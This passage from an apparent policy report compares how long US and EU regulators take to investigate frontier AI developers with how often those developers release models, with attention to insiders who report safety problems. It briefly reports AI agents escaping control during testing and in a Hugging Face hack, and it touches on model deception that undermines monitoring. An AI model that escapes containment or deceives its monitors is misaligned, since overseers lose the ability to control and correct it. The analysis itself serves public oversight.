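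Few tips end in charges. The agency filed 456 enforcement actions that year, which Sidley partners Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen describe as the lowest total in at least 20 years. Of these, 84 were against companies late with their filings and 69 followed from other proceedings. That left 303 standalone actions, or one for every 177 tips, complaints and referrals received. The ratio is rough, because many cases began in earlier years and some began without a tip.

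The SEC also closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case, a number it had never disclosed before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). That is more than three for every standalone action. Even if an insider's tip leads to an investigation, the SEC will probably close it without a charge.

Enforcement slowed further in 2026. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) estimates that the SEC filed 153 actions in the nine months to the end of June. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 explains some of the drop, but the 60 actions from April to June were about 58% below the average for those months in fiscal years 2018 to 2025. September is usually the busiest month, so the full-year total may look better.

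Cases against public companies have become especially rare. InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* reports that the SEC brought five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal year 2026, the fewest for a first half in at least 16 years.

None of this shows whether individual investigations have become faster or slower. Fewer cases could leave more staff for each one, but the SEC has also shifted its effort towards fraud, which it says takes longer to prove, and dropped work on record-keeping violations that it had resolved in bulk. Huffman and colleagues think that the SEC is becoming more selective, and that recent hiring may produce more investigations, fewer of which lead to a case. For an AI insider, the lower odds of facing a case probably matter more than a change of a few months in the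 average investigation time.

In February 2025 the SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose responsibilities include misconduct in securities transactions involving AI. A tip about an AI developer may therefore reach someone with relevant experience sooner than it would have in 2020.

### What the SEC can charge an AI developer with

To bring a case about a model's safety under securities law, the SEC would need a misleading statement to investors, perhaps about how the developer tests its models or what those tests found. In fiscal year 2025 the agency charged Allarity Therapeutics, a drug company, with hiding from investors the US Food and Drug Administration's harsh criticism of its main cancer drug candidate. The SEC did not have to judge the drug's merits. A case against a developer that told investors a model had passed safety tests it had failed would work the same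 way. The remedy would address the false statement, so the company could correct its disclosures, pay a penalty and keep selling the model.

The agency has already applied this law to claims about AI. In the same year it charged the founder of Nate, a private startup, with raising more than $42 million by making false statements about the company's use of AI. The SEC can have jurisdiction over a developer that is not listed on a stock exchange, because the law against fraud also covers private sales of shares.

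The SEC can also act against contracts that silence whistleblowers. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that stopped customers from voluntarily contacting the SEC. Staff should find this kind of violation easier to verify than a misleading safety claim, since the main evidence is the contract's wording, which takes no technical knowledge to read.

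The clearest AI example is a complaint about OpenAI that became public in July 2024. In a letter to the SEC's chair, whistleblowers alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements broke this rule. They wrote that staff had to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce all such agreements, tell current and former staff of their right to report, and pay a fine for each improper contract.

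OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It had begun removing them in May, after press reports about the terms, so the complaint did not prompt that change.

The SEC does not appear to have announced charges, a settlement or a closure over the agreements in the 29 months since. It rarely confirms that an investigation exists, so staff may have dropped the complaint at screening or may still be working on it. An investigation of average length opened in July 2024 would have led to charges by about July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and every later flagship up to GPT-6.2 Astra while the complaint had no public result.

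## How long FTC investigations take

A large FTC investigation of a technology company can take more than a year to reach a settlement. The agency's privacy investigation of Facebook took 16 months, and a court approved the settlement nine months later. Since 2023 the FTC has opened at least two investigations and two studies that cover frontier AI developers, and none appears to have led to an order against any of these developers. The latest investigation, of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, had been open for at least 85 days when the agency sent its first confirmed demands for documents.

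### Investigations and studies

The FTC uses enforcement investigations to find out whether a particular company broke the law. For an AI developer, the relevant law is usually the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. According to the FTC (2025), staff investigating such violations must use civil investigative demands to compel information, including written answers to questions. Under the U.S. Code, each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken. Staff therefore need to suspect a violation before they can compel a developer to provide information.

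FTC staff also need the commissioners to pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a single commissioner can then issue each demand. A company that objects can ask the full commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. A company that settles accepts an order without admitting liability, and the FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. The comment period alone would take up most of the 42-day window for Mythos Preview. A company that fights the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to the full commission and to a federal court. A contested order generally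 becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it, unless the commission or a court suspends it.

In a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC orders companies to answer questions about their business, and does not have to suspect any of them of breaking the law. The study usually leads to a public report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that staff often need years to collect and review the answers, write the report and get the commission's approval to publish it. The findings may lead to an enforcement case, but a study cannot itself make a developer change or delay a model.

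### The AI cases so far

The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret, so some start dates are approximate. The table shows how long finished cases took and how long the others had run as of December 5, 2026. It includes the Facebook case for comparison.

| Case | Type | Start | Latest known step | Months | Order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook privacy | Investigation | Mar 26, 2018 (FTC confirms it) | Settlement, Jul 24, 2019; court approval, Apr 23, 2020 | 16 to settlement, 25 to approval | Yes |
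| OpenAI | Investigation | Jul 13, 2023 (press reports it) | Demand for information | 41 so far | None known |
| AI partnerships | 6(b) study | Jan 25, 2024 | Staff report, Jan 17, 2025 | 12 | No |
| Companion chatbots | 6(b) study | Sep 11, 2025 | Orders to companies | 15 so far | None known |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Investigation | Summer 2026, before Jul 21 | Demands for testimony, Oct 26, 2026 | 4.5 to 6 so far | None known |

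The Washington Post reported the first OpenAI investigation in July 2023. The FTC had sent the company a demand of about 20 pages, with questions about data security and false statements ChatGPT made about real people. The agency does not appear to have announced a charge, a settlement or a closure since. It may have dropped the case years ago, so the investigation could have been much shorter than the 41 months that have passed without a public result.

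The FTC's study of AI partnerships was fast for an FTC study. In January 2024, the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, giving them 45 days to respond. It was studying how the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic and OpenAI affected competition, including any influence over decisions about new products. The staff report came out 358 days after the orders. OpenAI would release six flagship models in that time at its median release pace.

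Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, accepted in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a study of a fast-moving industry might have to be quick for the report to be relevant. But he argued that a brief study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and he objected to a section on the partnerships' possible effects. The study finished within a year, with all five companies under orders to answer, but the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) makes no judgement on whether anyone acted illegally.

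The second study concerns companion chatbots. Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, reported that the agency had sent letters to several social media and AI companies about possible harm to children and teenagers. The FTC wanted to learn how the companies had evaluated the chatbots' safety and how they informed users and parents of the risks. It would have been interested in an insider's evidence of poor testing. But the FTC announced no date for finishing the study, as Lennett pointed out in Tech Policy Press, and 15 months later it has taken no further known step.

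### The 2026 investigation

Press reports differ on when the current investigation began. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* puts the launch in the summer of 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21 and had been under way for weeks by September 30. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* cites a New York Post report that it had been going for months. All three accounts fit a start between June 1 and July 21, which makes the investigation 137 to 187 days old on December 5.

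The FTC confirmed the investigation on September 30 and sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

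At least 85 days passed between the opening of the investigation and the first confirmed compulsory demands, about a month longer than OpenAI's median release interval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period. The staff's work in that time is not public, but they may have collected public statements, interviewed people or asked the companies for voluntary answers.

The demands did not stop later releases either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two weeks after the FTC asked its executives to testify, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 34 days after the FTC sent its demand. OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28, but Walker reports the model had performed poorly in safety tests, and the FTC had not yet confirmed its investigation. An open investigation may still influence a company in ways that are not made public.

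The investigation also covers the evaluation group METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Evaluators like METR hold some of the best independent evidence about frontier models, so a demand for information from one of them could help the FTC check a developer's account. It could also make evaluators more cautious about what they write down.

### The Facebook comparison

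The Facebook case is a useful comparison because it began with an insider's account. On March 17, 2018, newspapers published the account of a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Nine days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook. On July 24, 2019, the agency announced a settlement with a $5 billion penalty and new requirements for how the company made privacy decisions. A federal court approved the settlement on April 23, 2020.

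If an FTC investigation of OpenAI took as long as the Facebook one, OpenAI would release eight newer flagship models in the 16 months to the settlement and thirteen in the 25 months to court approval. An investigation of an AI developer could easily take longer. Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC privacy order, so the agency could enforce specific commitments and seek civil penalties for breaking them. For a developer with no earlier order, the FTC would have to prove deception or unfairness, and a first order would not usually carry a fine. But the Facebook investigation covered years of conduct and ended in a very large penalty, and a case about one false claim could be simpler.

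The FTC's overview describes a waiting period for mergers but gives no deadline for finishing a consumer-protection investigation. The estimates in this section come from individual cases, so they are much rougher than the SEC's averages.

### What an insider would have to show

An insider's report is most useful to the FTC when it shows that a company broke a public promise about safety. The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer does, such as which product they buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

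Suppose a developer's website promises that the company tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and will not release one that fails. A tester then sees a failing result and a message from a manager approving the launch anyway. The FTC would need the exact wording of the promise, the test result and the company's pass mark, and evidence that the company released the model without fixing the problem. It would also need a reason to think the promise mattered to customers. Unlike the promise, which is public, the test result is likely to be known only to insiders.

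Original documents matter more than the insider's memory of them. FTC staff tend to doubt what a company under investigation tells them and to trust records its employees wrote in the ordinary course of business. An insider who takes those records risks a lawsuit. The FTC Act protects some parties that voluntarily report suspected fraud to the agency, but the examples in the FTC's overview are internet service providers and consumer reporting agencies, not employees.

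Vague promises are much harder to use. FTC staff can compare "we will not release a model that fails this test" with a test report, but no single document would disprove "we take safety seriously". This gives companies a reason to promise less. The theory is also weak for dangers during internal deployment, because customers may never have heard a specific promise about how a company's employees use an unreleased model.

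On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House pledge to police their own development, which may give the FTC more promises to check. Walker notes that the pledge's rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. If so, a company that broke one might also contradict something it had told its customers. It is less clear whether a pledge made to the president could mislead consumers on its own.

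A more serious problem for a warning before launch is that the company may not have broken its promise yet. In the example, the developer breaks it by releasing the model. The FTC could start earlier if the company had already made a false statement, for instance that outside experts had finished testing the model. It can also ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, but it would have to bring an emergency case, with much less time to collect evidence.

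The FTC's other theory, unfairness, fits a dangerous model better, since the agency could in principle act against a developer that had promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. But staff would have to predict the harm and weigh it against the benefits of a product that millions of people might want. Before launch, they could only guess at both, so a broken promise will usually be quicker to prove.

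### Which step takes longest

Gathering and checking evidence probably takes the most time. In the partnerships study, companies had 45 days to respond to orders issued in January 2024, but the FTC says its findings included information staff had as of September. That suggests seven or eight months of collecting and clarifying answers, followed by about four months until publication. In an enforcement investigation, the FTC also has to establish that the company broke the law, and the company has a stronger reason to resist.

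The 2026 investigation has a lot of evidence to cover. Walker cites an earlier Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. FTC staff will not need to study each one, but they have to decide which incidents contradict what a company told its customers. But the agency is overlapping some steps, since it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives 12 days after it demanded documents.

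An insider could save the FTC much of this work by naming one test report and the public claim it contradicts. Staff could then send a short demand for that report and the messages about it, and a cooperative company might answer within days. Staff would still have to confirm that the report described the version of the model about to go on sale, and the company could still object to the demand.

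Authorisation is faster when the commissioners want the case, and their views can change. In September 2024, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and wrote that the government should give the AI industry space to reach its potential. Two years later he was leading the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Walker, he still suspects AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He might find an employee who reports against an employer's commercial interest more convincing than a company asking for regulation.

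Ferguson also co-chairs the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which in October 2026 announced that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. A warning to his office could therefore lead to action elsewhere in government before FTC staff finish collecting documents.

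## How long state attorney-general investigations take

California sued OpenAI about two months after announcing that it was investigating the company. Investigations by large groups of states have taken longer. One into Meta over harm to young users took 23 months to reach a lawsuit, and a 42-state investigation of OpenAI has produced no public result almost six months after its subpoena. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious safety incidents within days, but neither law sets a deadline for the state to act on a report.

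### From a complaint to a multistate group

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many of these laws resemble section 5 of the FTC Act. An attorney general's office may start investigating because of consumer complaints, press reports, a tip from an employee or a call from another state. The office often begins with a letter asking the company to explain or change its practices. To compel answers, staff send a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, usually without asking a judge first.

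State offices can usually seek penalties for a first violation, which the FTC generally cannot. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a company with millions of customers could commit many violations with one misleading claim.

When several offices have concerns about the same company, they often form a multistate group. No law prescribes a procedure, so they do this by agreement. One or a few offices take the lead, and the others sign an agreement to share evidence and keep it confidential. The lead offices draft the demands, read most of the documents and negotiate with the company's lawyers. The company may sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the legal time limit for suing it while the investigation continues.

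Investigating as a group saves work, since one team can read documents for dozens of states and the company has to answer only one set of questions. But the states' lawyers have to agree on what to ask, which legal theory to use and what settlement to accept. Their laws differ, and each attorney general decides separately whether to sign. Most attorneys general are elected, so a state's position can also change when a new one takes office. A tolling agreement also removes one of the few deadlines the group would otherwise face.

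Each office keeps its own powers, however, and any member can sue alone.

### The Meta investigation

On November 18, 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced that they were investigating Meta, the owner of Instagram, over the platform's effects on children and teenagers. In May of that year, 44 attorneys general had asked the company to drop its plans for a children's version of Instagram. On October 24, 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and several others sued in their own courts.

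The investigation of Meta took 705 days from announcement to lawsuit. At its median pace, OpenAI would release twelve newer flagship models in that time. The response time was longer still, because the lawsuit did not by itself require Meta to change anything.

Two months before the states announced their investigation of Meta, the Wall Street Journal had begun publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, had copied before she left. The states therefore started with some of the company's own findings about teenagers, but the investigation still took nearly two years. Much of that time probably went on matters that Haugen's documents could not settle, such as how the company had designed its products over many years. An investigation of one false statement about a model's safety could be much quicker.

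### The 42-state investigation of OpenAI

The OpenAI investigation also began with a letter. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI to protect vulnerable users of their chatbots, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of the same group. The subpoena came 163 to 193 days after the letter, depending on the letter's exact date. Part of that delay may have been deliberate, to give the companies time to respond to the warning.

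The number of states involved is less certain than the date of the subpoena. The day after the subpoena, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) described it as coming from "several states". The Associated Press had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details but received no replies.

*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena sought documents on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, "deep learning models", company policies and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

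The group does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a closure since. By December 5, 2026, 176 days had passed since the subpoena, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the states take as long to sue after the subpoena as they took to sue Meta after announcing that investigation, they will sue in May 2028.

An open investigation does help an insider in one respect, by shortening intake. An OpenAI employee with test results showing that a new model was dangerously sycophantic could send them to an office that had already asked for records on the subject. Staff could then check whether the company had handed over the same results. The June subpoena would have been much less useful to an employee worried about a model's hacking ability, since the topics in the press reports concern how chatbots treat their users.

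### States that acted alone

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, eleven days before the multistate subpoena. Harvey reports that the suit grew out of a criminal investigation that the state had begun one to two months earlier, in April, after a shooting at Florida State University. The state accused OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state seeks penalties and product changes, including an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. ChatGPT had been on the market for three and a half years by then, so the suit was a response to harm and came far too late to affect the original release.

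Several states acted on the Hugging Face breach within weeks of OpenAI disclosing it on July 21. In August, a group of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24, 34 days after the disclosure, without waiting for the rest of the group.

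California announced a formal investigation in September, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates its opening to the same month. The state served a subpoena around September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on November 16.

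| Investigation | First step | Latest known step | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, multistate | Nov 18, 2021: announcement | Oct 24, 2023: lawsuits | 705 |
| OpenAI, 42 states | Jun 12, 2026: subpoena | None since | 176 so far |
| OpenAI, Florida | April 2026: criminal investigation | Jun 1, 2026: lawsuit | 32 to 61 |
| OpenAI, Alabama | Aug 24, 2026: subpoena | None since | 103 so far |
| OpenAI, California | September 2026: announcement | Nov 16, 2026: lawsuit | 47 to 76 |

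California's 47 to 76 days is very fast for a case of this size, but longer than the 42-day window for Mythos Preview. Counting from OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, the state took 118 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the day after California sued.

California moved quickly partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already described the breach in public, so the state did not have to discover it, and partly because it sued without waiting for all the evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it out over a problem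 every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The lawsuit in effect moves the rest of the investigation into court, where both sides can demand evidence from each other under a judge's supervision.

In its complaint, the state argues under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored its tests and how well it contained its models. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. An insider could support both claims with documents, as in an FTC deception case. The complaint also cites a general warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI.

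The other theory is public nuisance, which lets an attorney general ask a court to stop something that endangers the community. This could matter more to an insider with a warning about an unreleased model, because a nuisance claim does not depend on a promise to customers. California is using the theory against OpenAI's internal tests. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court accepts the theory, a state could act against a dangerous test or internal deployment before anyone launches the model. But the case was 19 days old on December 5, and a judge may well decide that nuisance law was not meant to cover internal testing.

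California is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI change its conduct. Unless a judge grants a temporary order, the company can continue as before until the case ends. The state has sometimes pressed a company sooner by letter. In January 2026, it sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand over sexual images made with its Grok model, in the same week it announced an investigation. The date comes from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

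### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

Unlike general consumer law, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply specifically to frontier AI developers. Both require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
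|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
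| Deadline for the state to act | None | None |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California deadlines come from the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the penalty comes from CalMatters (2025). The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on March 27, 2026. The New York penalties come from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when she signed the original law in December 2025.

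In both states, the developer must send the 24-hour report, unlike the others, to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority may be able to respond at once, but only to an immediate physical danger.

An incident report due within 72 hours could arrive before a launch when one due within 15 days might not. If OpenAI had discovered a critical incident on June 26, 2026, the first day of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, it could have launched the model on July 9 and still met California's 15-day deadline by reporting on July 11. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 29, ten days before the launch.

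Even if New York had received a report on June 29, it would have had no duty to act by July 9. The office must review reports from developers and "may review" those from the public, but the law sets no deadline for either. It may pass a report to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general, who would then have to investigate and sue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have given the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans, whereas the final version sends reports to the financial services department. The department therefore has to hand a case to the attorney general before anyone can seek a penalty.

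The safety assessments that New York requires developers to publish may not give officials any advance notice either. A developer must publish them "before, or concurrently with" releasing a model, so it can wait until launch day.

Insiders may find the frameworks more useful than the incident reports. A New York developer's framework has to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the developer must follow the framework. An insider could show a violation by comparing the published framework with an internal record of a skipped review, without proving that a customer had relied on anything. The New York law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

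Even so, the penalties are small for companies of this size. Harvey reports that OpenAI's planned share offering could value the company at nearly $1 trillion, so a $1 million fine would be negligible. A developer might worry more about the publicity or investors' reactions.

### Protection for employees

According to CalMatters, SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers many members of a safety team but may leave out an engineer or a salesperson who comes across the same evidence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees in California must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

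Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who used the channel on the first day of a 42-day warning window might receive one update before the launch. Employees can also report directly to the attorney general without waiting for an update, and SB 53 protects qualifying reports. According to a California Legislature summary, those reports are exempt from public records requests, which gives employees some protection from being identified.

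The RAISE Act offers employees less protection. MultiState lists a ban on firing employees who flag risks as one of the original bill's four aims, but no section heading in the final text refers to employees. New York's general labour law fills much of the gap, because it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. The RAISE Act also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so a contractor or former employee can use the same channel as a developer.

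### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public in the eleven months since it took effect. The largest known incident of the year, the Hugging Face hack, did not trigger a reporting deadline. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the hack fell below the law's threshold. California's complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents.

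New York would probably have reached the same conclusion. Under the RAISE Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts if it undermines the developer's monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Incidents like the Hugging Face one may be the best warnings officials get before something worse happens, but developers can lawfully leave many of them out of their reports.

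The title of California's November lawsuit cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. This suggests that the attorney general found older, broader laws more useful for the first big case against a frontier developer. SB 53 could still matter in such cases, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it cannot have been enforced yet. According to IRMI, only the attorney general can enforce it, so a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

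California may have received some incident reports without the public knowing, since SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first summary by January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The attorney general must start publishing an anonymised summary of employee reports on the same date, which may give the first indication of whether insiders have used the law.

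## How long European Commission investigations take

The European Commission took almost two years to impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Since August 2, 2026, it has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, including the power to order a model off the market. By early December it had used them only to ask for information. An insider who uses its whistleblower channel may wait three months for feedback, which is longer than the median interval between flagship releases at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

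### Cases against online platforms

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they cover an AI developer only if it runs a service of that size. The DSA is still a useful guide to how long AI Act cases might take, because the Commission has finished cases under it and would follow similar steps to impose a fine under the AI Act.

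The Commission usually starts by sending the company a request for information. If the answers leave officials suspicious, it formally opens proceedings and collects more evidence. It then sends the company preliminary findings, which list the suspected breaches, and the company can read the Commission's file and reply. The Commission can end the case by fining the company, closing the case, or accepting commitments that become legally binding on the company. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision.

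The Commission sent the social network X a request for information on October 12, 2023, and opened proceedings on December 18. It fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the breaches, which included a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users about who had a verified account and an advertising archive too unreliable for researchers to use.

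The case against X lasted 718 days from formal opening to fine. At their median release rates, OpenAI would release twelve newer flagship models in that time and Anthropic nine or ten. Developers released models less often when the case began, so OpenAI's actual number was probably a little lower. Segreto's averages for 2024 and 2025, which count somewhat more models, give about ten.

The Commission sent X its preliminary findings, which set out what it thought X had done wrong, on July 12, 2024, 207 days after opening the case. It took another 511 days to reach a decision. X contested the findings, and politics may have added to the delay, since the Trump administration opposed European penalties on American platforms. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could face the same opposition.

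The decision did not change X's service immediately either. The company had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other breaches. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission also kept open the part of the original investigation on illegal content and disinformation, and in January 2026 it opened a new investigation into X's Grok tool.

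The table compares the X case with others under the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and EU antitrust law. The last column shows how many flagship models OpenAI would release in the same time at its median pace.

| Case | Law | Formal opening | Outcome | Days | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | DSA | Dec 18, 2023 | Fine, Dec 5, 2025 | 718 | 12 |
| TikTok, advertising | DSA | Feb 19, 2024 | Commitments, Dec 5, 2025 | 655 | 11 |
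| AliExpress | DSA | Mar 14, 2024 | Commitments on some issues, Jun 18, 2025 | 461 | 8 |
| Apple and Meta | DMA | Mar 25, 2024 | Fines, Apr 23, 2025 | 394 | 7 |
| Google Android | Antitrust | Apr 15, 2015 | Fine, Jul 18, 2018 | 1,190 | 21 |
| Google Shopping | Antitrust | Nov 30, 2010 | Fine, Jun 27, 2017 | 2,401 | 42 |

Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reports that the Commission closed its TikTok investigation on the day it fined X, after TikTok made commitments. The TikTok case was only two months shorter than the X case, even though it ended in agreement. Commitments can be more useful than a fine for a safety problem, because the company has already agreed to change something. The Commission has acted much faster when it threatened an interim measure, as it did over the TikTok Lite app in 2024.

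The DMA regulates the market power of the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. The Commission should "endeavour" to decide whether a gatekeeper has broken the rules within 12 months of opening proceedings. It missed that target by 29 days in the Apple and Meta cases and then gave both companies 60 days to comply. Google's case seems to have taken much longer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the DMA in July 2026. If that fine ended the proceedings that the Commission opened in March 2024, they lasted more than 27 months.

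Antitrust cases have no such target, and officials have to work out how a whole market operates. The Google Shopping case took six and a half years, partly because attempts to settle it failed, and Google's appeals continued until September 2024. A case about a skipped safety test should be far simpler. A target also seems to help, even if the Commission can miss it. The Apple and Meta cases, which had one, were the shortest in the table.

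### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, as scheduled (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for these models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It does so through its AI Office.

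Models already on the market before August 2025 are not subject to full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay should make little difference to a warning about a new model, since even the oldest flagships counted earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came out a few days after the cutoff.

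The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. The office can then demand information, evaluate the model itself, or require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

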